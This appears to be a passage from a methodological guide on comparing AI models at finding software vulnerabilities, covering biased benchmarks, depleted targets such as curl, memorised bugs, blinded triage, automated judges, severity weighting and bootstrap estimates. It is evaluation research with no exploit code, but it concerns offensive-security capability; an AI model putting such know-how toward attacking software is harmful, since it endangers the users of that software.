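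A harness can narrow the search itself and stay on the top rung. The file ranking in Anthropic's harness, for example, used only the code, so it was part of discovery and counts toward the budget. The arm moves down the ladder only when the narrowing depends on someone's knowledge of the answer. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later test that relied less on such knowledge, in which cheap models scanned a thousand-file codebase in about ten minutes. The prompts were tuned to memory-safety flaws in C and C++. Such tuning is fair if the engineers did it without knowing the target's bugs and every model receives the same prompts.

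At every level below the top, the test should include sound code as well as faulty code. A fixed version of each faulty function is a demanding control, and a random sample of other functions gives a better estimate of how many false reports a real search would produce.

### Test sets made from one model's finds

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a benchmark from the blog "I've done some things", tests whether other models can do what Mythos does, using nine bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. Each model received the name of the faulty file and could read the rest of the code. GPT-5.5, MiMo and a Gemma 4 model each found four of the nine, although the Gemma model had extra attempts because its server kept crashing.

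A test set made only from bugs that one model found favours that model. Suppose two equally good models each find 40 of the 100 bugs in a program, and 16 of these are the same. On a test set made from the bugs the first model found, the first scores 40 out of 40 and the second 16 out of 40. A test set made from the bugs the second model found would reverse the result. *Will It Mythos?* contains only bugs that Mythos found, so other models get no credit for finding bugs that Mythos missed.

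Luck adds to the problem, because a model with a small chance of finding each of many bugs will mostly find different ones in a second campaign. Mythos might not find all nine again, so treating its score as nine out of nine overstates its ability. Rerunning Mythos under the benchmark's conditions would correct for luck, but the set would still consist of bugs that suit it.

Some features of the benchmark also hurt Mythos in the comparison. The blog's author used Opus 4.7 to vet the bugs and kept only those Opus could understand when pointed straight at them. This excluded any bug that only Mythos could understand, where its lead would be largest. The rule also favours Opus, which was one of the models tested. Naming the file removes most of the search, which may be where a stronger model gains most. The models also had network access and could have looked up the published flaws, although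 the author saw no sign that they did.

These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The results support only the conclusion that some other models can find some of these bugs in one attempt when pointed to the file. The author likewise writes that the data are too sparse for the benchmark to prove anything. Incomplete runs also distort the ranking. GPT-5.5 Pro came first with 50%, but it had found two of only four bugs attempted when its $100 budget ran out.

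A team that needs known bugs should gather them from several sources, such as fuzzers, human researchers and more than one model, and report scores separately for each source. If each model does best on the bugs it found, a single total mostly reflects how many bugs each source contributed. Counting every confirmed finding in a target, known or not, avoids this problem but requires more triage.

### curl and depleted targets

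A target is depleted when earlier searches have removed its easier bugs. The best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer describes a report he received on 6 May (Stenberg, 2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview had scanned about 178,000 lines of the code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Three of the others described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug.

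Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. He also gave the main reason for caution, which is that the first tools "had many more and easier bugs to find". Three AI scanners, AISLE's system, OpenAI's Codex Security and ZeroPath, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

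Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and in each campaign a model finds 60% of the remaining easy bugs and 4% of the remaining hard ones. The first campaign finds 30 easy bugs and 2 hard ones, and the developers fix all 32. An identical model then searches the fixed program and finds about 12 easy bugs and 2 hard ones. The second model looks less than half as good because most of the easy bugs were already gone.

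The second campaign's false-report rate also looks worse. If each campaign produces 8 false reports, they make up 20% of the first campaign's reports and 36% of the second's. Four out of five claims on curl may therefore have been rejected partly because earlier scans had left few bugs to find.

But depletion isn't the whole explanation, because plenty of bugs remained. AISLE (2026) reports that curl's June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by AISLE, including one more than 25 years old. OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, confirms that this flaw dates from version 7.7 and was still there in 8.20.0, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. One scan of unknown cost missed it, which shows little about what the model could do with more runs.

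The rest of the year shows how unreliable a sequence of scans is as a comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Search | Result after curl's review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | One Mythos Preview scan | 1 low-severity vulnerability |
| 24 June | All reporters, for one release | 18 vulnerabilities |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security | Nothing further |
| 24–27 August | AISLE | 6 low-severity vulnerabilities |
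| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 low-severity vulnerabilities, from 45 claims |

Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, compares AISLE's six vulnerabilities in August with zero for Mythos and Codex Security. AISLE filed 29 reports, and curl's team had confirmed six of them as vulnerabilities by the next release. Fort argues that the comparison was unusually clean because Stenberg had published the zero before AISLE ran its system. That order rules out picking a convenient baseline afterwards, but the searches were still unequal. Mythos and Codex Security had both scanned curl before, and the project had been fixing what they reported, so their zero excludes those earlier finds. AISLE's earlier finds were gone too, which makes its six more impressive, but Fort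 gives no budget for any of the systems. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the result and lists the curl project as a customer.

Three weeks later, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects, found what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. If the flaw was already in the code in August, AISLE had missed it. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed curl vulnerabilities for the year. The project had also changed its standard for confirming vulnerabilities by then, rejecting more of the far-fetched, low-severity claims, so the five findings from November and the six from August aren't quite comparable.

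### Order effects and separate copies

Drug researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, in which each patient takes both drugs, one after the other. The second result is misleading if the first drug's effect carries over. Researchers can often wait for the effect to wear off, but waiting doesn't help if the first drug cured the disease, and it won't bring back a fixed bug either.

Crossover trials of drugs usually randomise the order of treatment, but this solves only part of the problem for software. Suppose model A finds 60% of the bugs present in a program and model B finds 40%. They search two similar programs in opposite orders. Each program starts with 100 bugs, and those found by the first model are fixed before the second model searches. A finds 60 bugs when it goes first and 36 when it goes second, while B finds 40 and 16. The totals, 96 and 56, preserve the true difference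 of 20 bugs per program, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so a study that reports uplift as a ratio would exaggerate it.

A later search may have fewer easy bugs left to find, but it may also have better clues, because a published fix shows what kind of mistake the developers make and may be incomplete. The search behind the Mythos report on curl used the project's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

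The team freezes one version of the code and gives each campaign its own copy. No model has access to another's reports, notes or fixes, and nobody repairs the copies until all the campaigns have finished. If two models find the same vulnerability, both get credit. The team should report serious flaws to the maintainers promptly. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the frozen copies stay the same.

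Separate copies remove order effects within the study, but not depletion that happened before it, as with Opus 4.6 and Firefox 150. The team could use a version from before anyone scanned the code with AI, but the bugs in that version and their fixes are now public, so a recent model's training data may include them.

### Memorised bugs

A model that recalls a published vulnerability can report it without searching. This tends to favour newer models, whose training data usually extend later and so cover more published vulnerabilities. The resulting uplift would be real on old vulnerabilities but would not extend to new ones.

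*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much recognition matters. It introduced AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, which are flaws that break an application's own rules, such as a rule that users may create access tokens only for themselves. All of them came from public disclosures between January 2025 and March 2026, so hiding the software's identity was essential.

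For each vulnerability, the researchers first built a working copy of the application and an attack that succeeded against it. They then removed or replaced product names, version numbers, advisory numbers and revealing combinations of web addresses and ports, both in the source code and in what the running program displayed. They left roles, permissions and workflows unchanged. Finally, they replayed the attack to check that it still worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one. During the tests, a hidden monitor recorded whether the agent had caused the specific security violation.

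Six agent systems attempted every task once with access to the source code and once without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. The best, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts, and the average was 14.6%. Yang and colleagues then restored the names and version numbers for 20 of the vulnerabilities, without revealing the flaw. The success rate on those 20 rose from 21.3% (51 of 240 attempts) to 40.8% (98 of 240). For one application, Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

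The researchers chose the 20 applications partly by how the agents had done on them in the main test, which can distort a comparison. Here the distortion should be small and in the other direction. The agents had done better on these 20 than on the benchmark as a whole, so chance alone would have made a second set of runs slightly worse. But each system had only one attempt per condition, so the results for individual applications are less certain.

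Not all of the increase comes from memorised answers. The agents drew on explicit prior knowledge in 31.3% of the attempts with names visible, and in 24.2% they mentioned past vulnerabilities or suspected flaws in that product. In the other attempts that drew on prior knowledge, they used only general knowledge, such as how the product's interface works. Using that knowledge is a legitimate skill, since a defender who scans a well-known program won't hide its name. Recognising the product could also mislead an agent, as when Kimi K2.6 pursued old, unrelated vulnerabilities in Gitea, a code-hosting application, and missed the one that was there.

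A team can combine several defences, each with a weakness:

- Private code gives a model no published reports to remember, but outsiders can't check the results. Galea Curmi and Wilde found a compromise, with public code and unpublished vulnerabilities.
- A pinned build ensures that every model searches the same code. It offers no protection if the bugs in that build are already public.
- Dated fixes let a team keep only bugs that became public after every model's training data ended. The team has to rely on the dates that developers give, and a later update to a model may include newer data.
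- Cutting off the network stops an agent from looking up the answer, but not from remembering it. The team should also delete the version history, as *Will It Mythos?* did, because later commits may contain the fix.
- Anonymising the code reduces recognition but takes a lot of work. Some clues may survive, and Yang and colleagues saw agents try to guess which product they were attacking.

Unpublished bugs are the best defence if a team can handle the triage. If it has to use published ones, it can repeat AnonVul's comparison on a small subset, running every model with the names visible and then hidden. If the gap between two models shrinks a great deal when the names are hidden, recognition probably explains part of it.

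### Sampling targets before any model runs

A team that picks targets by hand may favour a model without meaning to, such as by choosing programs in which that model has already done well. Drawing targets at random from a stated population prevents this. The following procedure for vulnerability discovery addresses the problems above, though no source sets out a standard one.

1. Define the population from the estimand. "Open-source C libraries that parse untrusted files and had a release in the past year" is specific enough, while "important software" is not. If the decision concerns widely used software, put a minimum number of users in the definition.
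2. List every program that meets the definition on a fixed date, using a public package index or a similar source. Do not consult any model's past findings.
3. Sort the list into groups by code size and by past scrutiny, including fuzzing, professional audits and known AI scans. Otherwise a small sample might happen to consist almost entirely of programs like curl.
4. Draw targets at random within each group and publish the random seed. The number to draw depends on how unevenly the findings are spread, since a few targets may supply most of them.
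5. Check that each target builds and runs. Replace any that fails with the next one in the random order, and record why. AnonVul's researchers started with 154 candidates and dropped 7 that needed proprietary or licensed features and 15 that lacked enough public evidence.
6. Pin one version of each target by a rule that applies to all of them, such as the last release before the fixed date. Record which AI tools had searched it by then and which models those tools used, if known.
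7. Choose the rung of the ladder and write down exactly what every model will receive. Prepare a separate copy for each campaign, without network access or version history.
8. Set aside a few of the targets for the pilot and for tuning the harness.
9. Publish the final list, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it if the names must stay secret, before the first main campaign. After that, drop a target only for a reason written down in advance, and drop it for every model.

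If a team can't sample targets at random, perhaps because it has access to only one company's code, it can still choose the list of targets in advance and give every model the same copies. The result then applies to that code. To extend it to other software, the team would need to argue that the software is similar, especially in how thoroughly people and earlier models have already searched it for vulnerabilities.

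## Checking and counting findings in the same way for every model

When the campaigns end, the team has to turn each model's candidate reports into a count, with the same triage effort for every model.

### Six steps from report to count

1. Pool the reports from all arms into one queue, in random order, and have the same people check all of them. Triagers learn the code as they go and also get tired, so a team that finishes one model's reports before starting the next will judge the two differently. In the penetration-testing study, Yu and colleagues combined the accepted findings of 40 testers and one autonomous run into a single catalogue of 128. Two experts graded each entry independently and a third helped settle disagreements, so a finding earned the same points whoever had reported it.
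2. Hide which model wrote each report. A triager who expects the new model to be better may give its doubtful reports more time. Deleting the name isn't enough, because models have recognisable styles, so the team should also put every report into the same template. Good writing is a poor guide in any case. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that it used to go with careful analysis, but that the bottleneck is now deciding whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw.
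3. Reproduce each finding, with the same number of attempts and the same time limit for every report. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, the DeepBinary study, replayed each crash four times on fresh machines and accepted it if it occurred at least once. Of the 248 unique findings, 62 failed to crash the machine in at least one replay. A single replay would have reproduced about 89% of the accepted reports, so giving one model four attempts and another only one would create a gap of about 12% between equal models.
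4. Deduplicate by root cause, merging reports that one minimal fix would resolve. Crash traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed, are a poor substitute. When DeepBinary's researchers grouped 48 reports of ten known bugs by trace, they got 20 groups. A team that used traces for one model and root causes for another could double the first model's count. Models that share a flaw each keep their credit, whichever report came up first in the queue.
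5. Grade the severity of each distinct flaw once, after merging the duplicates. Otherwise the same flaw may count as critical for one model and medium for another.
6. Record every rejection and the reason for it, such as "false", "duplicate", "could not reproduce" or "ran out of time". If triagers write off one model's difficult reports as false and leave another's open, the false-report rates will differ for no good reason.

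### What a rejection means

A rejected report can still describe a real bug. Of the 58 reports that DeepBinary rejected, 12 lacked a required file and 21 contained a test program that failed to build, so more than half failed before anyone could check whether the bug existed. Ten of Kimi K3's 16 rejected reports failed because a program took too long to build. If all ten had described real, distinct bugs, Kimi would have had 25 bugs instead of 15 and tied with Grok. A time limit on builds is reasonable if the study measures whether models deliver usable reports, but if it measures whether they find bugs, the team should repair reports that fail for these reasons, under a rule that applies to every model.

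Scoring against a list of known vulnerabilities causes a similar problem. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a manual check of an auditing tool's first finding in each of 50 functions. Of these findings, 23 matched the list and 14 more were real vulnerabilities that the list had missed. Treating the list as complete would have counted 46% of the findings as correct instead of 74%, and this kind of error would be largest for a model that finds unusual flaws.

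Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define correctness as the share of a system's results that their recipient judges correct. They chose this measure because someone can check every result a system delivers, whereas nobody knows what it missed in real software. But different recipients apply different standards. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Pesoli calculates a rate of only 19.6% for Opus 4.6's earlier search of Firefox, in which 112 reports led to 22 vulnerabilities. Much of the almost fivefold difference between the two rates may come from how each defines a correct finding, rather than from a rise in accuracy.

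### The cost of a confirmed finding

Pesoli's cost model includes the cost of checking:

cost per confirmed finding = (generation cost + validation cost) ÷ (candidate reports × share that are real)

Generation cost is what the campaign spends on the model and its tools. Validation cost is the number of reports multiplied by the hours per check and the hourly wage. The share of reports counted as real must exclude duplicates to give the cost per distinct flaw.

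In this invented example, two models spend the same amount and find the same number of real flaws, and each check costs $100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Candidate reports | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that are real | 50% | 10% |
| Validation cost | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Real flaws | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per real flaw | $300 | $1,100 |

Generation costs $100 per real flaw for both models. Checking adds the cost of one check divided by the share of reports that are real, which comes to $200 for A and $1,000 for B. Halving B's token price would save only $50 per flaw. Automating the checks would save far more. If a check cost $1, a real flaw would cost $102 with A and $110 with B.

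In the model, every report takes equally long to check. In practice, a triager may dismiss a careless report in minutes but spend a day on a plausible one that turns out to be false, so the team should log the hours spent checking each report.

Pesoli also applies the model to the Firefox search. If each of the 112 reports took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The hours and wages are assumptions, but the estimates suggest that checking can cost as much as running the AI model. The estimated cost per finding in the OpenBSD search excludes the cost of checking.

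### When to cap human hours

If the people who will use a model have little time to read its reports, the study should cap checking hours as well as compute. Suppose models A and B each find 100 real flaws, but a volunteer project has time for only 200 checks. It confirms all 100 of A's flaws, but only about 20 of B's if it reads the reports in random order. A then has a fivefold uplift over B. The project would confirm more of B's flaws if B ranked its reports well, so the study's triagers should follow each system's ranking if real users would.

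A cap on checking would be misleading when measuring how many flaws a model can find, for example to judge the danger from a well-funded attacker. The team should then check every report, or a random sample from each model and scale up. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen reports from B are real, the estimate for all 1,000 is 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 140. The team should remove duplicates before sampling, because two reports of the same flaw will rarely both appear in a small sample, and the scaled-up count would otherwise include many flaws twice.

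An unplanned limit on how many findings are checked can hide a real difference. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the testers with AI produced 411 candidate findings and the testers without it produced 139. The experts excluded 25.5% of the AI group's candidates and about 19% of the other group's. If they had stopped after 139 candidates from each group, the large gain from AI would have disappeared, because they would have accepted about 104 candidates from the testers with AI and 112 from those without.

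Anthropic's dashboard shows how far checking can fall behind. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the outside firms had reviewed 17% of them. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The number of confirmed findings therefore depends heavily on how many hours the firms worked, and a better model might hardly change it. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 findings, and had sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without the outside check.

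When two arms have the same yield, the uplift can be a lower false-report rate. In the experiments by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GPT-5.5 had the same yield with the minimal prompt as with the engineered prompt plus CodeQL context. But its false-report rate fell from 10.0% with the minimal prompt to 5.3% with the richer one, or from about nine false reports per run to between four and five. If each false report costs $100 to check, the richer prompt would save about $440 per run and add about $8 to the model bill. With only two runs per prompt, the size of the drop is uncertain.

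The saving is largest when false reports are common. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Inkling, another model in that study, each found about 50 vulnerabilities per run, with false-report rates of 5.5% and 27.2%. A triager would read about 53 reports from DeepSeek and 68 from Inkling. This difference is useful but much smaller than the one between models A and B.

### Automated judges

People cannot read thousands of reports quickly, so many studies use a language model as the judge. DeepBinary judges each report with a single query to GPT-6 Sol. The model sees the report's explanation of the bug, the crash records from the four replays, and the unique reports already accepted from the same campaign. It doesn't see the agent's log or the test program's source code. A report counts only if replaying it produces a crash, so an agent can't get credit for a persuasive explanation alone.

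The researchers tested the judge on reports whose correct verdicts they knew:

- It accepted all 30 public reports of real kernel vulnerabilities.
- It rejected all 30 reports in which they had paired a real crash with a wrong explanation.
- It recognised all 48 reports of the ten known bugs as duplicates.
- Its grade for the bug's impact matched the vendor's in 95% of queries.

Giving the judge a disassembler did not help. With it, the judge used about 49 times as many input tokens and accepted a wrong explanation in 5 of 270 queries, each time because it had found a different, real defect.

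These are good results, but the tests were small. Thirty correct rejections are compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%, and the researchers wrote the wrong explanations themselves, so real agents' errors may be harder to spot. The duplicate test contained no distinct bugs with similar crashes, so it could not measure how often the judge wrongly merges such bugs. In the separate tool experiments, human reviewers undid 7 of the judge's 70 merges. In the main comparison, they changed only 10 of the 334 verdicts, mostly on impact or duplicates.

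There is also a conflict of interest, because GPT-6 Sol judged a contest that it won and an OpenAI grant supported the study. When Claude Opus 5 judged the same tests, its majority verdicts differed from GPT-6 Sol's only once, when it accepted a wrong explanation. This makes strong favouritism unlikely, though the tests did not look for it directly. A safer design would use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison, or two judges from different companies, with people settling their disagreements.

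Automated judges have done worse in other studies. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) reports that a language model was only 68% to 79% accurate at judging whether tests demonstrated a vulnerability. Two of the researchers therefore checked the tests independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

A different *SoK* paper (2026) covers the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated security systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The systems had to judge 13 vulnerability reports, of which 8 were valid. Two systems that did not require a proof got 10 and 9 right, while calling every report valid would have scored 8. Three others answered only when they had an input that triggered the flaw. Two of these made no mistakes, but one judged only seven reports and the other judged only one. The third matched its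 inputs to two invalid reports.

DeepBinary's judge probably did better because it had crash records and a narrow definition of a bug. Its accuracy may not carry over to logic bugs, which usually don't cause a crash. A team that uses an automated judge should have people recheck a random sample of the judge's acceptances and rejections for every model.

### Models that reject their own findings

Galea Curmi and Wilde audited the step in which 12 models rechecked their own reports, over two runs per model. Later review upheld 680 (55%) of the 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected.

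The loss was smaller than that figure suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw but kept another report of the same flaw. After removing duplicates, the audit found that the models had rejected 455 confirmed defects and kept 3,979, a loss of about 10%. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

But some models lost much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of the real defects it had found, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 kept 77%. Both had low false-report rates for vulnerabilities, at 5.9% and 5.5%, so a buyer who looked only at those rates would wrongly conclude that the two models were equally good at sorting real defects from false ones.

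Self-checking is a legitimate part of a harness, and a comparison of whole systems should count any real flaws it rejects as missed. It can't replace a shared check, because each model's reports would then be judged by a different standard. If the study measures how well models find flaws, the team should also add a random sample of each model's self-rejected reports to the common queue, without marking them as rejected.

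### Scores that reward flagging everything

In many tests, a model classifies one function at a time as vulnerable or not. These tests often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, September 2026) showed that F1 on these tests mostly reflects how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

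The mathematics explains why. Suppose half of the functions are vulnerable and a model flags each function with probability p, without reading it. Its precision is ½ and its recall is p, so:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + 2p)

F1 rises with p and reaches 0.67 when the model flags everything.

The remedy is to pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version and credit a model only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. Cichoń and Dmitruk scored the same answers both by F1 and by pairs, for seven models on six sets of pairs. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share it got right. The table gives results for four of the models on the largest set, which has 1,000 pairs, and adds a model that labels every function vulnerable for comparison.

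| Model | F1 | Flagged both | Correct | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same F1, but Grok got more than twice as many pairs right. The last column corrects for guessing by subtracting the share of pairs a model reversed from the share it got right. A model that flags code at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and reverses it equally often, so its difference averages zero. By this measure Opus 4.8 is ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, although Qwen got more pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models. For 37 of the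 68 models in total, the 95% interval for this difference included zero.

The models could still succeed in a real search despite their low scores. They were tested on isolated functions without tools, and some functions are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them. The bias matters for any comparison that counts correct detections but ignores false ones, as AISLE's FreeBSD test did until the team also tested the models on the fixed code.

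The same remedy works in a campaign on known flaws. The team runs each model on the vulnerable and fixed versions, and gives credit only if the model reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one. If a report comes with a test program, that program should trigger the flaw only in the vulnerable version. Galea Curmi and Wilde rank this as stronger confirmation than a test on the vulnerable code alone. New flaws have no fixed version, so the team has to rely on reproduction and false-report rates until the maintainers write a patch.

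### Severity weights

In a plain count, a harmless crash counts the same as a flaw that gives an attacker full control. Weighting findings by severity corrects for this, but it can also change which model scores highest.

DeepBinary weights each bug by the most that Microsoft's bounty programme generally pays for its type. An elevation of privilege, which lets an ordinary user take control of the machine, is worth $8,000. Remote code execution is worth $5,000, an information leak $2,000 and a simple crash $500. By this measure, DeepSeek's 19 bugs are worth more ($68,000) than Grok's 25 ($57,500).

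The table applies other weights to the same findings. The weights in the middle rows come from the severity scales of Galea Curmi and Wilde and of Yu and colleagues, though neither team used them for these four types of bug.

| Weights (privilege / remote code / leak / crash) | Grok | DeepSeek | Kimi | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 25 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 / 4 / 3 / 2 | 74 | 64 | 42 | 40 |
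| 8 / 5 / 3 / 2 | 81 | 81 | 46 | 49 |
| Bounty in dollars | 57,500 | 68,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 |

Grok leads DeepSeek when the weights are fairly flat, ties with it when they are steeper, and falls behind when a privilege bug is worth 16 crashes. GLM likewise overtakes Kimi as the weights get steeper. Sol comes first and Opus second under all four sets of weights.

Steep weights also magnify grading errors. In the tests of DeepBinary's judge, every error was a privilege bug graded as an information leak, which cuts the bug's value from $8,000 to $2,000. Two such errors among Grok's bugs would be enough to hide a lead over DeepSeek.

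Models tend to overrate the severity of what they find. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the ledger. A likely reason for the gap, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde, is that the source code a model reads doesn't show protections elsewhere, such as a firewall or a login system in front of the program. If a study used Claude's grades for one arm and maintainers' grades for the other, the first arm would seem to have almost 80% more serious flaws even if the findings were identical.

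The team should therefore choose its weights before it sees any reports, and have the same blinded graders rate every flaw. It should also publish the number of findings at each severity level so readers can apply their own weights. A maintainer worried about crashes and a company worried about intruders may reasonably prefer different models.

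## Estimating the uplift and its uncertainty

Once triage has produced a count for each model, the team has to calculate the uplift from the counts and estimate how much of it could be due to chance. The DeepBinary benchmark is a good test case because *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* gives each model's count on every target.

### Four estimates

Let Y₁(b) be the number of confirmed findings the new model makes at budget b, and Y₀(b) the number the comparator makes. Let b₁(y) and b₀(y) be the smallest budgets at which each model reaches y findings. The table defines four estimates of uplift and gives their values for GPT-6 Sol against Claude Opus 5, at 3 million output tokens per campaign.

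| Estimate | Formula | Sol against Opus | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in yield | Y₁(b) − Y₀(b) | 116 − 56 = 60 | Whether the extra findings justify a switch |
| Ratio of yields | Y₁(b) ÷ Y₀(b) | 116 ÷ 56 = 2.07 | How the gain compares with gains in studies of other sizes |
| Ratio of budgets | b₀(y) ÷ b₁(y) | about 2.4 at 56 findings | Whether money can make up for the weaker model |
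| Findings only one model made | Those in one set and not the other | At least 68 for Sol, at least 8 for Opus | Whether to run a second model as well |

A maintainer who wants to know how many more bugs a model would find needs the difference. The ratio is easier to compare between studies, but it is unreliable when the comparator finds few bugs. On the Windows graphics component, Sol found two bugs and Opus found none, so the ratio is undefined. At 2 million tokens, Sol led 73 to 42, a difference of 31 and a ratio of 1.74.

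The ratio of budgets has to be interpolated. Sol had found 51 bugs after 1 million tokens per campaign and 73 after 2 million. If it found bugs at an even rate between those points, it matched Opus's final count of 56 at about 1.23 million tokens. Opus needed up to 3 million, which gives the ratio of 2.4. In dollars the ratio is about 5.4, since Sol would have spent roughly $1,800 by then and Opus spent $9,788. The ratio can be estimated only for yields that both models reach. Nobody knows what Opus would need to find 116 bugs, or whether any budget would be enough.

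The ratio of budgets is usually the most useful of the four measures for decisions about restricting access. A ratio of 2.4 means an attacker without the better model can find the same number of bugs by spending 2.4 times as much. If the ratio climbs steeply as y rises, spending more is a poor substitute for the better model.

DeepBinary doesn't publish how many bugs Sol and Opus both found, but the counts on each target give a minimum for how many each model found that the other missed. On the Cloud Files driver, Opus found four bugs and Sol found one, so Opus found at least three that Sol missed. Adding up these differences over all the targets gives at least 8 bugs that Opus found and Sol missed, and at least 68 that Sol found and Opus missed, though the true numbers are probably higher.

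### Twelve targets, not 172 bugs

The total of 116 to 56 hides how unevenly the bugs are spread.

| Target | Sol | Opus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| refs.sys (disk-image parser) | 38 | 10 | +28 |
| ntfs.sys (disk-image parser) | 32 | 7 | +25 |
| spaceport.sys (disk-image parser) | 29 | 22 | +7 |
| tcpip.sys | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| ntoskrnl.exe | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| win32k.sys | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| HTTP.sys | 1 | 0 | +1 |
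| clipsp.sys | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| clfs.sys | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| vhdmp.sys | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| cldflt.sys | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| afd.sys | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| **Total** | **116** | **56** | **+60** |

The three disk-image parsers read the file-system data on an attached disk. Sol found 99 bugs in them and the other model found 39, while each model found 17 in the other nine targets. Sol's whole lead therefore comes from the disk-image parsers, and most of it from two of them. The mean difference is 5 bugs per target, but the median is 1.5.

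Sol's larger number of experiments may explain this pattern. According to the activity logs, Sol used about 2,700 output tokens per experiment on the test machines and Opus about 6,500, so Sol ran 2.4 times as many experiments. Experiments produced crashes more often in the parsers, where Sol recorded 7.4 crashes per 100 experiments and Opus 9.3, than on the other nine targets, where the rates were 0.8 and 1.5. Sol still ran twice as many experiments on those nine targets, but the two models recorded similar numbers of crashes (71 and 63) and found the same number of bugs. A buyer therefore has good reason to prefer Sol for testing file-system code, but this table gives almost no reason to prefer either model for network code.

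Other rankings change too. Grok leads DeepSeek by 25 to 19 overall, but trails by 6 to 8 outside the parsers.

Bugs in the same target tend to come together, so the 172 findings amount to fewer than 172 independent pieces of evidence. Developers repeat their mistakes, and an agent that has worked out how to build a malformed disk image can use the same method to find the next bug. Across all seven models, out-of-bounds reads make up 54% of findings in the parsers, compared with 16% elsewhere. Similarly, a drug trial that takes 50 blood samples from each of 12 patients still has only 12 patients.

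The target is therefore the unit to count when estimating how the models would compare on other software of the same kind. Sol did better on eight of the twelve targets, Opus did better on three, and they tied on one. If each of the eleven untied results were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. This test is weak because it ignores the size of each lead, but it shows how little evidence twelve targets provide.

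### A paired bootstrap over targets

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data a team already has. For two models and 12 targets, it works like this:

1. Put both models' counts for each target in one row.
2. Draw 12 rows at random with replacement, so that some targets appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each row whole. This is what makes the bootstrap paired.
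3. Add up each model's counts in the draw, then calculate the difference and the ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list are the ends of a 95% interval.

One draw might include ntfs.sys and afd.sys twice each, leave out vhdmp.sys and clipsp.sys, and include the other eight once each. Sol's total would be 148 and Opus's 67, for a difference of 81 and a ratio of 2.2.

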